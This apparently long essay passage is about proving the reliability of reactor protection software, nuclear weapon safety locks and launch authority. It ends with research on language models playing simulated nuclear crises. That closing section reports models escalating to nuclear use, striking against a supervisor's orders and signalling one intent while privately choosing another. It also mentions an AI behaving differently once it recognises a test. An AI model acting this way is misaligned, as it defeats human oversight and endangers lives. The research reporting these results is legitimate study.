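Slower changes followed. British commanders recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The US Army changed Patriot's software and displays, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The Cove, an Australian Army website, uses the Tornado's loss as a lesson for soldiers about to receive a different air defence system.

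These repairs were incomplete. In 2006 the Army tested new software it had developed largely to fix the faults exposed in Iraq, and Hawley reported in 2007 that similar friendly-fire errors were "still all-too-frequent". Hawley wrote in 2017 that these errors still occurred when tests departed from the script, and that training had not become substantially longer.

Ding blames the way the military buys software. Contractors settle the design early and don't hear from the soldiers who will use it until near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley found another obstacle in how the Army handled test results. The programme's managers had to produce a repair plan for any faulty equipment a test revealed, and evaluators tracked their progress. Evaluators could report poor training to the commands responsible, but had no authority to make them fix it.

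## Reactor protection software: how much testing can show before first use

The software that shuts down Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in Suffolk, England, had to work in its first real emergency, which the operators hoped would never come. Nobody wanted to discover its faults through failures in use, as the Army had discovered some of Patriot's in a war.

Sizewell B has two automatic protection systems. The primary system is a computer program of about 100,000 lines that reads sensors and shuts down the reactor when conditions become dangerous. The secondary system is a backup that uses directly wired switches instead of a computer. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report for the British safety authorities, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) explain that the automatic system has the main responsibility for the first 30 minutes of an emergency. Operators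 can help, for example by switching in another cooling system, but they cannot override the shutdown.

Engineers state the requirement as a probability of failure on demand, where a demand is any occasion when the system must act. The target was one in 1,000 for the software and one in 10,000 for the wired system. If the two fail independently, both will fail on one demand in ten million. Independence is more plausible here than between two programs, because switches and software tend to fail in different ways. Even so, The Independent reported that the British Computer Society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in such a long program and suggested upgrading the wired system. The regulator replied that it was already addressing any safety issues the society had raised, according to Hansard (1993), the record of Parliament.

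### 4,603 demands without a failure

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of demands. The chance that it handles n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that p is below one in 1,000, a tester needs a test that a program with p of exactly one in 1,000 would pass no more than 1% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9.

The program must therefore handle 4,603 demands without a single failure. A worse program would be even less likely to pass.

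Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe this test for an unnamed reactor with the same target. The utility volunteered to run 5,000 simulated demands, but the regulator's licensing decision rested on qualitative arguments. At Sizewell B each test took about five minutes, which gives a sense of how quickly stricter claims become impractical:

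| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Demands without failure (99% confidence) | Time for one test rig |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 4.6 billion | 44,000 years |

The British nuclear industry dealt with this by requiring less reliability from its software. Under its guidelines, nobody was to assume a probability of failure below one in 10,000 for a safety-critical program (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). An even more modest target was acceptable at Sizewell B because the plant had a wired backup.

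### After a failed test

If the program fails during the test, engineers have to find and fix the fault, because no regulator would license a reactor with a known fault in its protection system. Littlewood and Wright show that requiring the repaired program to pass only another 4,603 demands can be too lenient. An early failure suggests that the programmers did poor work or that the problem is unusually hard, and starting the count again ignores that evidence. Even an unrepaired program would pass if engineers repeated the test often enough.

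Their alternative is to count every demand since testing began. In their version of the calculation, a program needs 4,602 demands in total if it never fails, 6,635 if it fails once, and 8,402 if it fails twice. A program that first fails on demand 1,000 must therefore handle another 5,635 without failing after it is repaired, while one that first fails on demand 4,602 needs only another 2,033.

This rule gives no credit for the repair, which can make a program worse as well as better. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse. NORAD's first attempt to catch its false warnings in June 1980 failed within days. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, would restart the count after any change to the software, unless someone can justify keeping the old results. That would be a heavy burden for a military system that needs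 regular updates, since each update would erase the record it had built up.

### A million years of testing

Some systems have no simple backup and need to be far more reliable. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for aircraft controls. Such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but would still produce only one failure on average, which is too few for a good estimate.

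Fixing bugs and projecting the improvement forward does not avoid the wait. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in tests of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

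Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. As with the warning sensors of 1980, the benefit depends on independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

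Voting can still help. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of the same experiment in which three voting versions were five to nine times as reliable as one. If the versions in the three-version example had failed independently, voting would have improved reliability by a factor of more than 300,000, but engineers can't assume independence without evidence. A century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure that occurs once in ten million hours.

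Butler and Finelli do allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. The expected time on test is

R × K × t / P,

where R is the time each test takes, K is how often the system receives an input in real use, t is the length of the mission and P is the acceptable probability of failure. With a tenth of a second per test, ten inputs a second and the same one-in-a-billion target, the answer is 1.14 million years. With one input a month, it is 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one. At Sizewell B's five minutes per test, the 16 days would become about 130 years.

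### What a clean record predicts

A passed test gives a limit on the failure rate, but a government deciding whether to switch a system on would want to know how likely it is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini work this out for an observer who starts with almost no idea how reliable a program is. After x hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

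x / (x + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. For a 99% chance of getting through the next year, it would need to have run for 99 years without failure. By the same rule, if Perimeter had been switched on for all its forty years, it would have only an even chance of going forty more without an accidental launch.

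An observer can be more confident in a program if evidence other than the test, such as experience with similar products, gives good reason to expect it to be reliable. If a company's last ten programs all met their targets, an observer who knew nothing else would put the chance that the next one will too at 11/12, or 92%. That is respectable for most purposes but poor for a launch system. *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) also found that even an excellent record for earlier products adds only modestly to confidence in a new one.

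The figure of 4,602 demands depends on the starting assumption that every failure rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. This assumption puts most of the belief on very high failure rates, which a few thousand demands without a failure easily rule out, so it is less neutral than it looks. A sceptic could reply that the program might fail just rarely enough to pass the test.

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the chance that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and the method finds the worst conclusion consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, applied it to claims that 4,602 failure-free demands would support under the neutral-looking assumption, such as a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands.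 The conservative method required between about 39,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands. If the assessor's stated beliefs are too coarse, then after a single failure, no number of later successes can justify the claim.

The method can also justify more confidence in a program with a clean record. Suppose an assessor can justify a 90% belief that a program contains no faults, and assumes nothing about how often it would fail if it did contain one. After any number of demands without a failure, the chance that the program will handle the same number again is at least 97%, instead of about 50%. With a 50% belief that the program is fault-free, the figure is 83%. A single failure would reduce the guaranteed chance to zero, because it would prove that the program has a fault, and the assessor has assumed nothing about how often a faulty program fails. Conservative methods therefore show more precisely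 what a test can support, but assessors still need strong evidence from other sources.

### Do the tests resemble the emergency?

All these calculations assume that the tests match the operational profile, the mix of situations the system will meet in real use. It is reasonable to aim for this match with a reactor because physicists understand how reactors behave, and Littlewood and colleagues say engineers know the possible demands and how often each should occur. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, used a test reactor's risk assessment to identify emergencies, then simulated the physics to produce realistic sensor readings.

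Preparing the tests is harder than the statistics. According to REF 2021, a British assessment of university research, the problems in statistical testing lay in simulating the system's environment and choosing tests from it at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the remaining doubt concerns the test equipment and whether it judges each result correctly. British engineers still rely on such tests. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2024), whose inspectors visited the trials of Hinkley Point C's protection software in Germany, reported that testing played a significant role in the safety case.

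Daniels and Tudor think that statistical testing of software rests on too many doubtful assumptions. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would work for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4. The new rocket flew in conditions that the software's designers had not planned for, and the launch failed.

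Both examples are fair warnings about relying on a long record, but the leap-day fault is a weaker objection to well-designed tests. If testers gave each of 4,603 demands a random date from the four-year cycle, they would have about a 96% chance of including at least one 29 February. But testers can only choose to vary conditions they have thought of, and they might not realise that the date could matter. Littlewood and Strigini reply to critics of probability in general that uncertainty about software remains even if engineers decline to put a number on it. That seems right, but the number should include the doubt about whether the tests were realistic.

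### Testing a launch system

A system that only had to respond to nuclear attacks would fit Butler and Finelli's exception well, because demands would be rare and a computer could simulate each one quickly. At one second per test, 4,603 tests would take 77 minutes. Testing a claim of one failure in a million demands would take 53 days.

But the system must also avoid launching when there is no attack, every time it checks its sensors. Suppose it checks them once a second for ten years, and the government accepts a 1% chance of a false launch in that time. The acceptable chance of error per check is then about 3 in 100 billion, and showing that the system meets this limit would require about 145 billion tests without an error. At a tenth of a second each, these would take 460 years on one computer but less than six months on a thousand.

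Computers could therefore run enough tests, but testers couldn't confirm that the tests resemble a nuclear war, because there is no record of one to compare them with. They would have to rely on experts' guesses about how an enemy would attack, which sensors would survive and what readings the damaged ones would give.

Designers could test a system against the recorded false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. This would be useful, but those alarms had unrelated causes, and someone writing tests in early 1979 would probably not have included a chip that replaced zeros with twos. An enemy, unlike a reactor fault, might also search for gaps in the tests, and an AI system that recognised a test might behave differently in real use.

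Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to include such doubts by treating the system as certain to fail whenever an assumption behind the tests is false. A government that was 95% sure its simulations were realistic could then claim a chance of failure no lower than one in twenty, even after a billion tests without a failure. This may be too harsh, since a system might cope well with situations its testers never imagined. But the government would need evidence of that before relying on it, and more runs of the same simulation would not provide any.

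Reactor engineers also have the advantage of a safe state. An unnecessary shutdown is a much smaller problem than a missed one, so they can design the system to shut down when it is unclear whether a shutdown is needed. A launch system has no equivalent because it must always launch on a valid order and never without one (the always/never dilemma).

The other advantage is a backup that also leads to the safe state. Either of Sizewell B's systems can shut the reactor down, which is why its software needs to meet only a modest target. An independent check on a launch system could block mistaken launches, but it might also block a launch that the president had ordered. A second system that could launch by itself would make retaliation more certain but add another way to start a war by mistake.

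### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it should do, for every possible input, whereas tests check only a sample of inputs. Software is unusual in that it can be perfect. It doesn't wear out, so a program with no design faults will never fail, though the hardware it runs on still can.

Proof could supply some of the outside evidence that testing needs. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that efforts to prove a program has no bugs are evidence that it is perfect, not that it has any particular failure rate. Believing that the program may be perfect makes a clean record stronger evidence in the conservative calculation. But it is hard to say how strong that belief should be, because Littlewood and Strigini also found that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned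 out to be false.

Errors in the proof are the smaller problem, since computers can check each step. Littlewood and colleagues judged that proving a large program correct was very expensive, but not excessively so compared with the testing that safety-critical software normally gets. They added that programmers have to plan for a proof from the start, and that the structure of most real-time software makes proof difficult. They recommended isolating the most critical functions, so that engineers can reason about a small program instead of the whole system.

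The larger problem is that the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues report that a high proportion of serious design faults come from misunderstandings about what the software should do. A proof that the program meets its specification would not reveal such a mistake. The Patriot computer that labelled a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile used criteria that were far too broad for Iraq, and proving that it applied them correctly would not have saved the crew.

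Code for a simple launch rule would be easier to prove correct than most software. Perimeter's reported conditions, an explosion and lost contact with the leadership, would fit in a few lines, and a mathematician could prove that the code never launched unless both were met. But a single accidental explosion in Moscow could meet both, and a program with no faults would then authorise the launch.

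## Locks and safety devices on nuclear weapons

Designers have less to prove about a system's safety if most faults leave it unable to act. American engineers learned to build nuclear weapons this way, partly because of an accident in which a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory mainly responsible for the safety of American nuclear weapons, assessed the accident in a 1969 memo. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), Jones counted four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air, the breakup of the aircraft defeated two more, and the fourth was a simple low-voltage switch.

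Sandia had already reported on both bombs a month after the crash, and the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises its findings. In the first bomb, the breakup pulled out the safety pins on the generator that supplied its power. The parachute opened, and the bomb went through its normal arming steps until the switch, which was set to "safe", stopped it. The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The crash turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts inside, which the bomb needed to explode.

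Most of the safeguards responded to the bomb leaving the aircraft and falling, which happens in a crash as well as in an attack. A crash could therefore defeat several at once and leave only the switch to prevent an explosion.

The switch held, which is some evidence in its favour. But *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history of weapon safety by the Sandia engineer Weaver, notes that Jones knew of several bombs that had flown with the switch armed because of shorted wires or human error. A 28-volt signal from the aircraft operated many such switches, and a loose wire in a crash could supply the same voltage.

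Earlier bombs could not have exploded this way because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use. In the late 1950s the United States moved to "sealed-pit" weapons with the material already inside, which were quicker to use and could fit on missiles. A briefing officer told President Eisenhower in 1958 that the chance of one exploding by accident "approaches zero".

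### The criteria of 1968

Officials had no agreed standard for how safe a weapon should be. Weaver describes an early Defense Department study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended limiting the yearly chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. Even if the limit for atomic bombs applied to all of them combined, it would allow a 33% chance of an explosion within 50 years. Agencies also cited risk figures without making clear whether they applied to one weapon or to all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

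Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's committee for dealing with the Atomic Energy Commission, set exact limits in 1968. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, reproduces what are now called the Walske criteria:

| Situation | Highest acceptable chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in a billion per weapon, over its lifetime |
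| Accidents and other abnormal conditions, such as fire | 1 in a million per weapon, each time |
| The weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million (counting any nuclear yield above that of 4 pounds of TNT) |

For an arsenal of 10,000 weapons that each last 30 years, the first limit allows about one chance in 3 million per year. The second allows about one chance in 250,000 when a bomber carrying four bombs crashes.

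The criteria define abnormal conditions as those in which nobody expects the weapon to stay fully reliable. This eases the always/never dilemma, because after a crash the weapon only has to be safe. But the first two limits cover only faults in the weapon's own components before it receives the signal that begins arming, so a weapon that a president launched because of a false warning would still meet them.

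### Strong links and weak links

Engineers could not show by testing alone that a weapon met these limits. By the method used for reactor software, demonstrating a one-in-a-million risk would take about 4.6 million simulated accidents without a failure, and each would probably ruin the parts involved. Real accidents are much too rare to help. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if all 32 had been fair tests, they would only rule out a risk above about 9% per accident, with 95% confidence. Several were not fair tests, because the bomb had no capsule inside.

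Sandia's engineers instead studied how parts behave when they burn or break. Many of their assumptions turned out to be wrong. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. In 1972 the laboratory developed a design approach called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which has three main parts:

1. **Isolation.** A metal barrier surrounds the parts that can set off the weapon and keeps out stray electricity.
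2. **Strong links.** These tough switches are the only way through the barrier. One opens the path only when it receives a "unique signal", a complex pattern that engineers chose because accidents are very unlikely to produce it. The weapon does not store the pattern. Another strong link responds to the motion of a real flight.
3. **A weak link.** This is a part the weapon needs in order to explode, such as a capacitor, built to fail permanently at a temperature well below the one that would damage the strong links or the barrier.

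If the unique signal had 24 steps, each with two possible values, a random pattern would match it about once in 17 million tries. Stray electricity that produced a thousand random patterns a second would match it in less than five hours, on average. Strong links prevent this by locking permanently after one wrong signal.

In a fire, the strong links will eventually fail too, so the weak link has to fail first. Wolfgang compares this "thermal race" to one between a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar. Designers put the links close together because a fire on only one side of the warhead might otherwise heat a strong link first.

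Engineers assign each strong link a failure probability of one in 1,000. If the failures of two links are independent, both will fail in one accident in a million, which meets the limit. A third safety device lowers the probability that all three fail under normal conditions to one in a billion.

This argument is attractive because it relies on simple physical facts that a laboratory can check, such as which of two materials melts first. The engineers don't need to know what started the fire. In 1964, a bomber slid off an icy taxiway and burned, exposing its bombs to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. A weak link should still work in any fire that heats it before the strong links fail.

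### Where the argument is incomplete

The one-in-a-million figure depends on the strong links failing independently. If one accident in 100,000 breaks both of them without destroying the weak link, the true risk is about 11 in a million, or 11 times the limit. Testing the links separately could not reveal this kind of joint failure. Even the one-in-1,000 figure for a single link would take thousands of destructive tests to establish by testing alone, so it also rests partly on analysis.

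Drell's panel thought the approach was sound and relatively cheap, but concluded that it was "physically impossible" to confirm the figures for every contingency. It recommended independent "red teams" to look for dangers that designers had missed, and wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who called a weapon safe. One reason for its caution was that new three-dimensional computer models had recently shown that older two-dimensional ones were sometimes misleading, and that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than experts had believed.

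Electrical safety also does not stop a crash from setting off the high explosive and scattering plutonium, as happened at Palomares in Spain in 1966. The criteria set no numerical limit for such accidents.

The larger failure was that the government took so long to use the new devices. Only about half of the stockpile had them by 1990. A review in the mid-1970s had found that nobody could predict when some weapons would explode in abnormal conditions, or even show how unsafe they were. According to the Archive's account of a Sandia history, senior officials decided that further study and gradual improvement were enough, because no accidental nuclear explosion had happened yet. When Sandia's staff showed visiting officials a display of burned circuit boards, some of the officials reacted angrily.

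William Stevens, a former Sandia safety specialist, wrote in a history published by the National Security Archive in 2022 that the risks "cannot ever be really known". That is probably true of the exact figures, but a weapon with two strong links and a weak link is clearly safer than one that relies on a switch that a loose wire could operate.

### Coded locks and a second person

Strong links protect against accidents, but a person who can send the right signal can still fire the weapon. By the early 1960s, the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some for use by allied forces. President Kennedy stopped sending more until there were plans to fit them with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent a weapon from working until someone enters the right number.

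The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. An attached memo by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, describes an electromechanical lock for longer-range missiles and most bombs. Some bombs would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Kennedy chose the widest of five options, at a cost of about $23 million.

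Wiesner listed four possible aims for the locks, from easiest to hardest: stopping a single disturbed person, meeting legal requirements for American control, stopping unauthorised use by troops in a crisis, and making a stolen weapon useless. He thought the locks would work well against a disturbed person and would deter unauthorised use by troops, but that making a stolen weapon useless would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

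A lock's value depends on who holds the code. Wiesner pointed out that officials could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready for use as it was without a lock. Doing so would also remove most of the protection against unauthorized use by that officer.

The two-person rule, a simpler protection, forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon. A 1961 Sandia report recommended it along with coded locks. Engineers also built the rule into bombers by adding a second arming switch in a separate part of the cockpit, so another crew member had to confirm the decision to release a bomb.

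Besides the lock code that makes a weapon usable, crews need authentication codes to confirm that an order came from someone entitled to give it. With both in place, a forged order cannot fire a locked weapon, and a stolen lock code is not enough if the crew insists on a valid order. But neither check can show that the president had good reason to give the order.

Military officers worried that safety devices would stop weapons from working when needed. In the late 1950s the Army objected that an extra switch on missile warheads would make them less reliable. When Sandia's engineers called such devices "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, wrote in 1959 about balancing safety with "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". He also disliked the cords that pulled out the bombs' safety pins. Those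 cords helped to arm the first bomb at Goldsboro, which supported his objection to them.

The objection to extra switches seems weak if they are well made. If each of two strong links blocks a valid signal once in 1,000 uses, only about two weapons in 1,000 will fail. Coded locks are a more serious problem because they can all fail together. If there is a 1% chance that headquarters is destroyed before it can send the code, there is a 1% chance that no locked weapon will work.

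This concern was strongest for submarines, which can be hard to reach by radio. The Navy used a removable part to control its other nuclear weapons, but considered this "intolerable" for submarine missiles because of the loss of readiness. In 1990, Drell's panel found that a submarine's crew could still physically launch without a code from outside, although the authority to launch had to come from outside. The panel suggested reviewing whether to keep this arrangement.

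### Authority given in advance

Pre-delegation prepares for the loss of headquarters by giving commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, so it relies on trusting people instead of adding locks. Eisenhower approved it for air defence in 1956 and for a few top commanders in late 1959. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* sets two conditions for the Strategic Air Command to use this authority: an authenticated nuclear attack on the United States, and no way of contacting the Joint Chiefs. The fail-deadly Perimeter system reportedly checks similar conditions, but a general could ask whether a single explosion made sense as an attack. The general's authority also lapsed as soon as communications returned.

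*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower tightened successive drafts of the instructions so that nobody would assume authority "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven commanders were to read them. But the instructions also covered a major assault on American forces abroad, and did not clearly require that the assault be nuclear.

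According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war. Kennedy left the predelegation instructions in place anyway, including during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack, and concluded that only the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A year later he still recommended renewing the instructions, and President Johnson renewed them.

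By then the orders also called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change in October 1968. One of them, Walt Rostow, told him, "This was dangerous." The new orders allowed a limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

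Nobody had needed to follow the old orders, so Johnson could correct them before they caused harm. For the same reason, the mistake went unnoticed until somebody reread the text. According to Bruce Blair's research, pre-delegation continued at least into the late 1980s, but its present status is not public.

Kennedy's locks conflict with Eisenhower's instructions, because a commander with authority to fire a locked weapon also needs the code. Each extra copy of the code makes retaliation more certain but the lock less secure. Suppose each headquarters with the code has a 50% chance of surviving an attack and a one-in-1,000 chance of releasing the code wrongly, independently of the others. Going from one headquarters to five cuts the chance that retaliation fails from 50% to 3%, but raises the chance of a wrongful release from 0.1% to 0.5%.

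### Four methods and their costs

Designers of other systems that take irreversible actions could use the same methods, but each makes the system slower or less likely to act when it should.

The first approach is to make inaction the default, as strong and weak links do. The drawback is that a weapon disabled by fire or a wrong signal stays disabled, even if the fire came from an enemy attack and the president now wants to retaliate. This drawback is easy to accept in peacetime, when having a disabled weapon does little harm.

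Designers can also remove abilities the system does not need. A bomb without its nuclear capsule cannot cause a nuclear explosion, whatever happens to its wiring, but inserting the capsule takes time and is impossible on a missile in flight. A less drastic option is insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident than the ordinary kind but has only about two-thirds of the energy for its weight. The Navy chose the ordinary explosive for the Trident II missile, where using the insensitive kind would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, accepting smaller explosions, or losing perhaps 10% of the missile's range.

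Independent approvals make wrongful launches less likely but give more people the power to block a valid order. If each of two officers would wrongly approve a launch once in 10,000 times, both would do so once in 100 million. If each would also fail to carry out a valid order 1% of the time, the order would fail about 2% of the time. Requiring any two of three officers lowers that failure rate to 0.03%, while wrongful approval rises only to about three in 100 million. This is a good tradeoff if the officers are independent, but if they are all looking at the same false warning, a third officer may add very little.

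The last method is to split an irreversible act into stages and let people cancel at each one. Bombers suit this well, since they can take off and fly towards their targets before anyone makes a final decision. In *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the commander to warn crews that they might be recalled on the way. But bombers are slow, and a recall works only if the message reaches the crew. Keeping bombers in the air to save time also put their bombs at risk in crashes, such as the one at Thule in Greenland in 1968, after which the United States ended the practice.

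Dividing a process into stages helps only if something reliably stops the system at each one. In launch exercises for the Army's Pershing II missile, a computer stopped the countdown one second before takeoff. Stevens feared that somebody could turn an exercise into a real launch, and formally objected. The Army's solution was to put a separate device, which needed its own coded signal, on the rocket's first stage.

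Pauses also take time. If three pauses each independently caught 80% of mistaken launches, fewer than 1% would get through. But at two minutes each, they would take up six of the roughly ten minutes a president might have. Once a missile has left its silo, the launch can no longer be cancelled.

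## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, is much harder to inspect than a coded lock, which engineers can take apart to see how it will behave. Researchers therefore mostly study how a model might act in a nuclear crisis by giving it a role in a simulated one. Officials may use such a model to assess a crisis or draw up options for a leader, who then has to decide how far to trust its advice.

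Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models make decisions for invented nations, with options from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 for 12 later models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

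### The rules of Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led rival states, one with more and better nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

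On each turn, both players assess the situation and predict the other's next move. Each then publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. They move simultaneously, so neither sees the other's signal or action until the turn ends. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scores them from −95 to 1,000, with the first limited nuclear strike at 450, but the players see only written descriptions. The player who takes the more forceful action gains territory, and a big enough lead wins the game.

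Any action at the nuclear level, even an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration, has a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more forceful. Only the player who has the accident is told that it was unintended. If the risk is 10% a turn, a player who stays at the nuclear level for ten turns has a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the players to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

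### With and without a deadline

In nine games, the players knew only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory then won. The table shows the results, leaving out wins against a copy of the same model.

| | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action score, no deadline | Average action score, deadline |
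|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior far more than the other models'. Without a deadline, the median of its most forceful action in each game was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, between two threats to attack the enemy's cities. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne counts every action that scores at least 450 as reaching this level, including those threats, so the figures may include some games in which GPT-5.2 fired no nuclear weapons. The deadline hardly affected how forcefully Claude and Gemini acted on average. Claude won less often with a deadline mainly because it lost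 all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2.

One of those games was a contest for mining rights that ended on turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude had just noted that GPT-5.2's actions had matched its signals for five turns in a row, and predicted another conventional attack. Claude's summary of the record was accurate, but the record covered only earlier turns, and this was a case of the last-round problem.

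### Eighteen turns of restraint

In another game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini had 20 turns, and each was told that losing would destroy its government. Payne describes GPT-5.2's first 18 turns as restrained, though only by the standards of the tournament. On turn 17 it signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out a conventional offensive.

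On turn 19, losing on territory, GPT-5.2 chose an "expanded nuclear campaign" of several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then raised this by three steps, the maximum, to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen to use nuclear weapons on a large scale, but not to destroy the enemy's cities.

Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional effort, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it did so deliberately. The evidence that it planned this seems weak. GPT-5.2 signalled the nuclear campaign honestly on turn 19, but Gemini could not see the signal before it moved. GPT-5.2's stated reasons concerned its position on turn 20, not surprise. It makes little difference to an opponent, however, whether a long record of restraint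 is a trick or just stops predicting behaviour near the end. The strike came one turn before the deadline, so an opponent who became cautious only on the last turn would have been too late.

All three all-out wars in the tournament happened in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 started two of them by accident, one when an accident turned a final warning into an attack. Gemini started the third deliberately, on turn 4 of a game with a scenario where the side that struck first would probably survive. The two accidents illustrate the risk in what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance.

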